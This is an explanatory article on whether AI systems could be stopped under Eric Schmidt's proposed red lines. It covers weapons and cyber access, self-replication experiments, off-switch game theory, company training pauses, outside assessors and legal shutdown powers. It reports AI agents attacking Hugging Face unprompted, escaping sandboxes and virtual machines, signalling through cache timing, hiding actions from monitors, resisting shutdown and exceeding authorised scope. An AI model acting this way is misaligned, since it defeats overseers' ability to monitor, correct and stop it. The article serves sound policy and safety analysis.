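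In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic objected to letting a model fight without people, not to all use of frontier models in war. Schmidt draws roughly the same line. The Week cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran after announcing that it would move away from Anthropic's AI.

### Nuclear weapons and the United Nations

In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a position close to Schmidt's red line. An AI system that could order a launch would clearly violate this principle, but one that only reports an incoming attack would not, even if a president had ten minutes to respond and no other source of information. The statement did not include a way for either side to verify the other's compliance.

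At the Nuclear Threat Initiative event, Schmidt wasn't very worried about AI in the nuclear systems of the time, because he believed they still ran on floppy disks that are hard to hack. The US Air Force had replaced the disks in its nuclear messaging system in 2019. But he expected modernisation to increase the risk, and he warned of "Dr. Strangelove scenarios" in which AI systems make critical decisions about nuclear use. He wanted a human to have the final decision over nuclear weapons, drones and other autonomous weapons. That requirement is stricter than Directive 3000.09 and is probably the best evidence of what he means by "direct access".

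Governments have discussed other autonomous weapons for years in Geneva, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a text. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding ban by the end of 2026 on autonomous weapons that work without human control and can't comply with the laws of war. News searches found no account of what the conference decided.

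Even a successful conference would have had to choose between vague phrases. "Meaningful human control", which many campaigners want, would probably rule out more weapons than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but an engineer couldn't determine from either phrase whether 29 seconds is long enough.

### Is a hacking model already armed?

Cyberattacks are the hardest case for Schmidt's line, because a model that can write a working attack has made the weapon itself and needs only a network connection to use it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines Critical, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI began releasing the model two days after the rating, but limited its full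 hacking abilities to a small group of approved users and made the public version refuse advanced requests.

In later OpenAI tests reported by Infobae, models had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine until they could run any code on the target. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. Five independent attempts would give GPT-6 Astra about an 85% chance of at least one success and GPT-6.2 Astra about 98%, but the attempts probably aren't independent, because a model that fails on a difficult flaw once is likely to fail on it again. GPT-6.2 Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems during tests by Irregular, a security firm. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

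If the ability to attack is enough to cross Schmidt's red line, OpenAI should have switched Astra off on 1 September. That would also have taken it away from defenders, who can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. But Schmidt said "access", and on that reading a model inside a sealed laboratory has no weapon until it can reach somebody else's computer. OpenAI's restrictions make more sense on this reading, because they are meant to limit what the model can reach and who can direct it.

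However, a model with these skills may be able to create its own access. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone first giving them a weapon. Refusals are also an imperfect barrier. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get round their rules, and OpenAI had to adjust their limits. OpenAI has also built something closer to what Schmidt wants, a central system called Control Room that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them.

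Directive 3000.09 doesn't help define access to cyberweapons because it excludes cyber capabilities. A usable red line might define direct access to a cyberweapon as an AI system's ability to attack a computer without the owner's consent and without a person approving the attack. This definition would allow authorised testing and defensive work. It would also cover a model that nobody had meant to arm.

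If a model designs a pathogen for a biological weapon, somebody still has to make it in a laboratory. The model has no direct access to the weapon, so Schmidt's red line doesn't apply, although the design might be the hardest part. The Beijing scientists' list covers this case better because it rules out substantial help with such weapons.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of MIRI made a broader objection at the museum, with Schmidt on the panel. He argued that humanity is dangerous because it can develop weapons itself, not because somebody else gave it guns. Put 10,000 naked people on the savanna, he said, and "they bootstrap their way to nuclear weapons with their bare hands." He thinks that ability is what would be extremely dangerous to automate, though he agreed that giving AI guns, which many people see as the big danger, raises issues people need to discuss. The museum's transcript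 seems to attribute some other remarks to the wrong panellist, but this one answers a question that the host, Neil deGrasse Tyson, had just asked Soares about his book.

If Soares is right, a rule about access to weapons protects people only from systems too weak to make their own. A stronger system would cross the line only after it had built a weapon, and by then switching it off might no longer work. Hacking is already a small-scale example of how a system could make its own weapons.

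The comparison is limited, though, because people needed thousands of years, mines and factories to get from the savanna to nuclear weapons. An AI system in a data centre would probably work much faster, but it would still need materials and either robots or human help, and people could notice and interfere when it tried to get or use them. A red line on physical weapons therefore has some value even against a very capable system.

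Schmidt objected that Soares's account made "an enormous number of assumptions" and depends on discoveries nobody has yet made. He said AI systems don't choose their own objectives and that people tell them what to want. That became harder to maintain four months later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Schmidt agreed that there are red lines at which people should have "a serious conversation" about control. His example was self-improvement, not weapons, and he didn't mention unplugging.

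### Who could check

People inside a military programme could check this line more easily than any of Schmidt's others. They could trace every route from the AI system's output to the firing command, find the step that needs a person, and try to fire without that step. The directive already requires weapons to use technology that relevant staff can audit. It also calls for a written record whenever the department decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review. Inspectors would have to repeat the check after each software update, since an update could remove the human step without visibly changing the weapon.

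Outsiders can check very little about whether an AI system has access to weapons. The latest public version of the US targeting doctrine dates from 2018, and the public learned of the 2026 revision because Bloomberg's reporters saw it. Foreign governments have even less information. Satellite images can show how many missile silos there are, but not whether a launch order needs a human signature. The wreck of a drone may show which chips it carried without showing whether a pilot chose the target. The US and Chinese presidents could therefore keep or break their promise on nuclear weapons without the other side knowing.

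Even insiders might not notice when an AI system crosses the red line by gaining access to cyberweapons. An auditor can list the connections a company has given its model, but the list would not include connections the model finds for itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used connections they had found this way.

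## Could the systems be switched off?

When George Stephanopoulos asked whether a self-improving system could counter an attempt to unplug it, Schmidt said somebody had better have a hand on the plug, Fox Business reported. Whether anyone could switch off such a system depends mostly on where the model's weights are and who controls the computers that run them.

| What people want to stop | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops |
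|---|---|---|---|
| a training run | the developer or the data centre's operator | minutes | work on the next model |
| a hosted model | the developer or its cloud providers | minutes to hours | every product that relies on the model |
| agents already at work | whoever runs them or supplies their model | seconds to hours | their legitimate tasks, perhaps half finished |
| an open-weight model | nobody can stop every copy | never | – |
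| copies after self-exfiltration | the owner of each computer, once somebody finds the copy | unknown | other work on those computers or networks |

The times are rough estimates, and they start when somebody in control of the computers decides to act.

Halting a training run is the easiest of these shutdowns. Engineers save the weights at intervals, so a halt loses only the work since the last save. The main expense is idle chips. If a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a halt wastes $4.8 million a day. But the saved weights are still a partly trained model, and anybody with access to them could resume the run.

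A hosted model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, and customers reach it over the internet. Developers often spread such a model over several data centres, so staff can't switch it off by unplugging one cable, but they can stop passing requests to it. They can also cut off only some customers. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Cutting off everybody would be technically simpler because it wouldn't require checking nationalities, but it would disrupt far more businesses. A developer could reduce the disruption by moving customers to an older model that it still trusts.

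An agent relies on its model to choose each step, so it stops soon after the model does. Anything it has already started, such as a program on another computer, may continue. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database could do more damage than letting it finish. Infobae reported that OpenAI can stop its own models' tasks through Control Room, which it built before expanding its staff's use of GPT-6.2 Astra in its programming tool Codex.

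The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but that doesn't affect the copies people already have. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and governments persuade 99% of them to delete their copies. The remaining 100 can still run the model, and any of them can upload it again. Cloud companies could refuse to run it, which would make large-scale use harder but wouldn't stop people who have their own chips.

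### Would the system leave the switch alone?

Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Bengio and his colleagues argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

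Their game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but isn't certain what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act without asking, which includes disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means telling the human what it plans and letting her switch it off if she objects.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth, on average:

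- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who knows the action's value: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring to the human, because she allows its action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Her decision gives the robot information it didn't have.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. The robot should therefore defer to her if *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43, and switch itself off if *e* is higher.

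A robot that switches itself off too readily is useless but not dangerous. A robot becomes dangerous when it is confident that the action is good, because its best alternative to deferring is then to act without asking. The next table keeps the payoffs at +10 and −20 and changes only the robot's confidence.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which deferring is no longer best | What the robot does then |
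|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | acts without asking |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | acts without asking |

A robot that is 99% sure of its decision has a reason to bypass a human who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. Allowing this is sometimes the right design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a system much more capable than its operators might treat their shutdown commands roughly as the car would treat the toddler's.

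A fixed error rate is a simplification. The original paper mostly assumes that people err when little is at stake and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

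All of this assumes that the robot wants what is best for the human, which developers don't know how to guarantee. If it is pursuing some other goal, it learns nothing from her objection about whether it is achieving that goal, so it has no reason to accept the objection. The result can also fail if the robot has another way to learn what she wants, because it might then disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself.

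The human must also know enough to judge the action. If she knows only the odds of 60% and 40%, she will press the switch every time, since the action is worth −2 on average. If the robot has private evidence that this particular action is good, its expected payoff is 10 from acting and 0 from asking. It would bypass her even though they have the same goal and she is behaving rationally. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who don't see the same things. This is close to the situation Schmidt describes, in which people no longer know what a system is learning.

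Making the robot less certain would give it more reason to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company that advertises how much its agents can do without asking therefore has a commercial reason to make them more certain.

In the game, the robot can disable its switch. A model in a data centre doesn't automatically have that power, because an engineer can cut the electricity whatever the model prefers. To avoid being shut down, the model would have to get its weights onto a computer that the engineer doesn't control.

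### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. The models' success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, though the tasks were simplified and took place in controlled environments. AISI said models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It also had no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

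In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concluded that models couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication. One obstacle was that cloud companies check customers' identities before renting them computers. But an AI system that breaks into a computer doesn't have to pass that check.

Three months later, Palisade Research, a security laboratory, demonstrated this route in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Its researchers told models to find a weakness in another computer, break in, install the necessary software, transfer a model's weights and start a working copy. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reported that the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year.

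The 81% is less alarming than it sounds, because the model that achieved it wasn't copying itself. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*, a Romanian report based on Euronews, gives the separate results:

| Model doing the hacking | Weights it copied | Success rate |
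|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 19% |

The smaller Qwen model, which runs on a single high-end graphics chip, did better than the larger one. In one run it spread through four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes per jump. The researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working.

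The researchers had deliberately left weaknesses in the target computers and told the agents which machines to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who wasn't involved, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes to each new computer would attract attention. The transfer takes over 13 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two hours at a tenth of that speed. This transfer-size objection is weaker for smaller models, such as one that fits on a single chip.

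None of these runs would cross Schmidt's line on self-copying, because the researchers gave permission. But they bear on whether a system that did cross it could be switched off. It is also unclear whose permission Schmidt means by "without our permission". A criminal could release a model that copies itself onto other people's computers. It would have its operator's permission but not the computers' owners', and it would be as hard to stop as a model that had nobody's permission.

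Newer tests suggest that a group of copies can succeed even when each one is unreliable. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), researchers released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, into an isolated virtual network. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies could keep returning to difficult targets until one succeeded, and switching off one copy would not stop the others.

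Anthropic extended the question to household devices in October. Its experiments suggested that small models might be months away from replicating on poorly protected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Models with under 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) could do the steps separately but struggled to complete them in sequence. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the sequence in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic said that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that models carrying their own weights would follow soon after.

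If an agent copies only its software and still sends requests to a company's hosted model, the company can stop every copy by blocking the agent's account. Once each copy has its own model weights, nobody can stop them all this way.

### Finding every copy

People can shut down an AI system that copies itself without stopping each copy instantly, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition for such a system to persist as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where λ_spawn is the rate at which copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them.

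For example, suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each makes a new one every 10 hours on average. If defenders remove each copy after an average of 8 hours, about 15 are left after a week, and those still have to be found. If removal takes 12 hours, the number doubles roughly every 42 hours and passes 16,000 within the week. A modest improvement in detection can therefore determine whether the number of copies shrinks or grows.

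Palisade's public simulator produces a much more frightening figure, 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or a doubling about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers and defences as weak as those in the tests, and Palisade calls the figure an upper limit. Real copies would run out of suitable machines, because few computers have chips powerful enough to run a good model. Anthropic expected the systems it studied to replicate slowly. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, nevertheless says "we're rapidly approaching the point" at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Palisade's experiments are better evidence that AI is approaching that point than that it is doing so rapidly.

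Defenders also need to know whose system they are looking for. RAND, an American research organisation, held an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* reports that correctly identifying who was behind the attack was a key need in shaping international responses. Even in the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI had the agents' records, the victim disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the copies are in several countries, defenders who find the developer must still get each computer's owner to cooperate.

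### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if a catastrophic AI had already spread around the world. The study, also published by RAND, covers three options that one country might carry out alone at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would be better whenever people know the target's location. His pessimism is therefore about an AI that has already spread, and the study doesn't show that ordinary shut-offs would fail.

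The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where they produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would protect many of the computers inside. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection.

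The power grid is more exposed, so the attack might cripple people's ability to respond while leaving the AI's best computers intact. The attack would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer examines two ways of doing this through its software:

- Networks tell one another which routes lead to which addresses, using a system called the Border Gateway Protocol. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so Washington couldn't simply order them to do it.
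- The domain name system translates names such as a website's into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day after a shutdown. An AI that used numerical addresses directly might hardly notice.

Governments could also disconnect the physical links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect, and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. But there are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would always get through.

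An internet shutdown would disrupt banks, public safety and industrial control systems, but it wouldn't delete any copies of the AI. People would have to find the copies without using the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the rogue system with other AI. "Digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find its copies and delete them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative. A hunter with strict limits might lose to a rogue AI that has none, but loosening those limits could let the hunter go rogue too. The hunter's one advantage would be that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

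Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting until a system copies itself before unplugging it. A system that has tried and failed to copy itself is still in its developer's data centre, but once it has succeeded many times, all the measures left for stopping it may do enormous damage.

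### Switches in chips and data centres

Engineers could build in better ways to switch AI systems off in advance. Under one proposal, each advanced AI chip would work only while it held a valid digital licence, signed by a regulator or manufacturer. The licensing body could then stop the chips by refusing to renew their licences, without having to send a shutdown signal that a hostile system could block.

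The length of the licence would determine how quickly the chips stopped. With 30-day licences expiring evenly through the month, half the chips would stop within 15 days and the rest by day 30. With one-day licences, all of them would stop within a day, but a one-day failure at the licensing body would also stop the chips that hospitals and banks depend on. The regulator could reduce that risk by giving critical services longer licences, though a dangerous model could then keep running longest on their chips.

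Licensing wouldn't affect chips already in use that lack the feature. Someone who stole the signing key could keep an illegal system running or refuse licences to a rival. Foreign buyers might avoid chips that another country could disable. Licensing data-centre chips also wouldn't control a small model running on a television box.

Switching off a data centre would require less new technology, because its operator can already cut the power. Backup batteries and generators may keep the computers running unless somebody disconnects them too. The shutdown controls should be on a separate network that the AI can't reach, and staff should practise using them. Vermeer cites Guillotine, a design by the computer scientists James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali for isolating malicious AI. It combines special software with physical measures, such as a mechanism that disconnects the network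 cables.

These measures work only if the model has not been copied to computers elsewhere. MIRI's proposal to keep large collections of chips in monitored facilities would help, because inspectors would know which buildings to disconnect.

### What people can stop today

People can stop a frontier model today if its weights have never left its developer's control. The developer can halt its training, withdraw it from customers and cut the power to its computers. No model in the replication tests prevented its developer from doing this. Agents that depend on such a model can also be stopped, as long as somebody recognises what they are doing and is willing to interrupt their work.

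Nobody can recall an open-weight model, however dangerous it turns out to be. There is also no reliable way to remove a capable system that has copied its weights to computers around the world. No public evidence shows that a frontier model has done that without being told to, and a large one would still have trouble finding enough chips and avoiding detection. A small model that somebody released deliberately is the more immediate problem.

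These two cases may merge as open-weight models improve. Palisade expects open-weight models to catch up soon with the closed models that are already finding serious software flaws. A developer may therefore be able to switch off the first model that can spread well, but not an open-weight model that can do the same a year later. A developer can switch off an open-weight model only before publishing its weights.

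## Who has the authority to switch AI systems off

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, and in June a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline. None of these stoppages happened because a system had crossed one of Schmidt's four lines. The law rarely requires anyone to switch an AI system off, and the people who know a system best usually have the most to lose from stopping it.

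### The companies' own pauses

A developer needs nobody's permission to stop its own models. It also has the logs and the engineers who can interpret them, so it would probably be the first to know that a system had crossed a line. But stopping costs money and lets competitors catch up. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its tougher security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

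| Company and date in 2026 | What prompted the pause | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | the Hugging Face attack, then signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | risky research runs; training of models meant for release; the largest planned run | training resumed after two weeks, and the largest run went ahead on 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | a model in training got onto the internet | training and internal use of the most capable models | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
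| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | the model's public release, planned for October | OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic, 30 November | no incident, according to the company | training of its next model | due to last at least six weeks |

Anthropic had also said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

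Before its September pause in training, OpenAI had built an "offline world" for its models, a stored copy of part of the web where they could practise browsing. One model found a way out through a mistake in how OpenAI had set up the domain name system. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

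During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the research environment to find weaknesses. Some escaped from virtual machines, programs that imitate a separate computer and are meant to confine whatever runs inside them. Others passed messages by changing data in a processor's cache and measuring how long it took to load, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

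Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also didn't announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, 22 days after it did so, and until then anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause was still on.

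The events behind these pauses don't fit Schmidt's lines well. The July agents communicated without permission, and OpenAI's staff had known about a message board for weeks. But when the agents' activity brought down a server early that month, OpenAI treated it as a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed testing. It stopped the test only after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on its own systems. The September model reached the internet, but there is no report that it copied itself there. GPT-6.1 Astra's fault comes closest to Schmidt's vaguest statement, his advice in Sydney to unplug systems that are "doing their own thing". Anthropic's November delay is about the pace of self-improvement, but the company doesn't claim to have lost control. OpenAI stopped work when a system reached something it wasn't supposed to, or when the company feared that it might.

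### Who decides inside a company

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, its executives decide on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject", and a board committee oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval that includes halting a model's release. That would be a real power over products, but it would do less to control self-improvement, since a model can help build its successor without going on sale.

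OpenAI expects its on-call engineers to pause an activity unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. It aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, so the whole process should take about an hour. In the summer, OpenAI took eight days to open a security incident after staff traced an alert to the agents' message board, and it resumed testing soon afterwards.

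This OpenAI rule is the closest thing to a working red line at any of these companies, because it has a trigger, a deadline and a default. It covers likely violations of a "critical security boundary", which would include a model copying its weights to an outside computer. It probably wouldn't cover agents using a private code on an approved channel. OpenAI set the rule itself and can change it. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% on top of what the monitored work uses.

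On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a run would stop unless somebody could justify continuing it. OpenAI would like the documents to become "safety cases", the detailed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare, but calls that standard aspirational for now.

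### What the assessors can see

Outside assessors could tell the public that an AI system has crossed a red line, even if its developer would prefer to keep that quiet. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

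Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

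Critics say the arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

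The Slack restriction matters because an assessor who could read the model's records but not the staff's messages might have found the agents' message board but missed the 27 June decision to let the test continue. Even an assessor who found both would have to persuade OpenAI to stop, or publish the findings and hope that somebody else made it stop.

### The order of 12 June

The US government has already taken a leading model off the market, largely by accident. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. The order was the first known use of export controls against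 a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic believed the concern was that users could get Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. The models had not acted on their own initiative. Only Schmidt's red line on weapons comes close to covering this case, and only if a hacking tool counts as a weapon.

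Anthropic complied but objected strongly. It said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow method, and that this shouldn't be a reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Two days before the order, the company had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* pointed out. Anthropic said this order hadn't followed the fair, fact-based process it wanted. The two positions are consistent, but the episode suggests that a developer will dispute almost any shutdown, even if it supports the power in principle.

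The order shows that the US government can act quickly when it wants to, but export controls are an odd way to switch off a model because they restrict who may use it. American staff could presumably have kept running both models internally, and a company able to check nationality could have kept its American customers. The order also didn't keep this family of models off the market permanently. By early December, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which appears in a comparison of subscription prices that Mowshowitz quotes.

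### Other federal powers

Some of the president's emergency powers might extend to AI. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, he can close facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether that covers the internet, let alone a data centre training a model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions in an emergency, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad and the transaction involves a foreign interest. That law therefore fits an American company's internal research poorly. Congress wrote neither law with AI in mind, so a developer that received such an order could challenge it in court while its system kept running.

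Congress has considered more direct powers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. A company that deployed an untested system would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders would ban uncontrollable AI altogether. Senator Mark Kelly's two bills on human responsibility in military AI, introduced in June 2026, hadn't passed by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Congress had not created a general power to shut down AI systems by early December.

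The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI, which he calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, and OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for admitting its four assessors. The accord has no legal force. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a Super Intelligence Force. The appointment alone gives Clayton no legal power over private companies, although he presumably has access to intelligence that most regulators lack.

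Trump has an incentive to avoid a shutdown. Frudd reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Switching off a leading American model for crossing a red line could well destroy that much value.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required an off switch for AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, but the bill did not become law. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for doing so.

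SB 1047 would have made each company draw its own red lines in advance, which is close to what Schmidt has in mind. It didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded, since the developer couldn't control them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

The laws that followed focus on disclosure. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish their plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to be able to fully shut down their models, as SB 1047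 would have. Officials would learn sooner than before that a system had crossed a red line, but the main penalty available to them is a fine.

States can also sue AI companies, as California did with OpenAI in November. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A judge might eventually order the company to change how it works. But California sued four months after the attack, and a lawsuit is a slow way to stop a system that is copying itself.

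### The European Commission

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to remove a model. Under the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but if a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

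The European Commission also has a stronger right to information than most regulators. Providers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, including by requesting access to the source code, and independent scientists can alert it to a danger.

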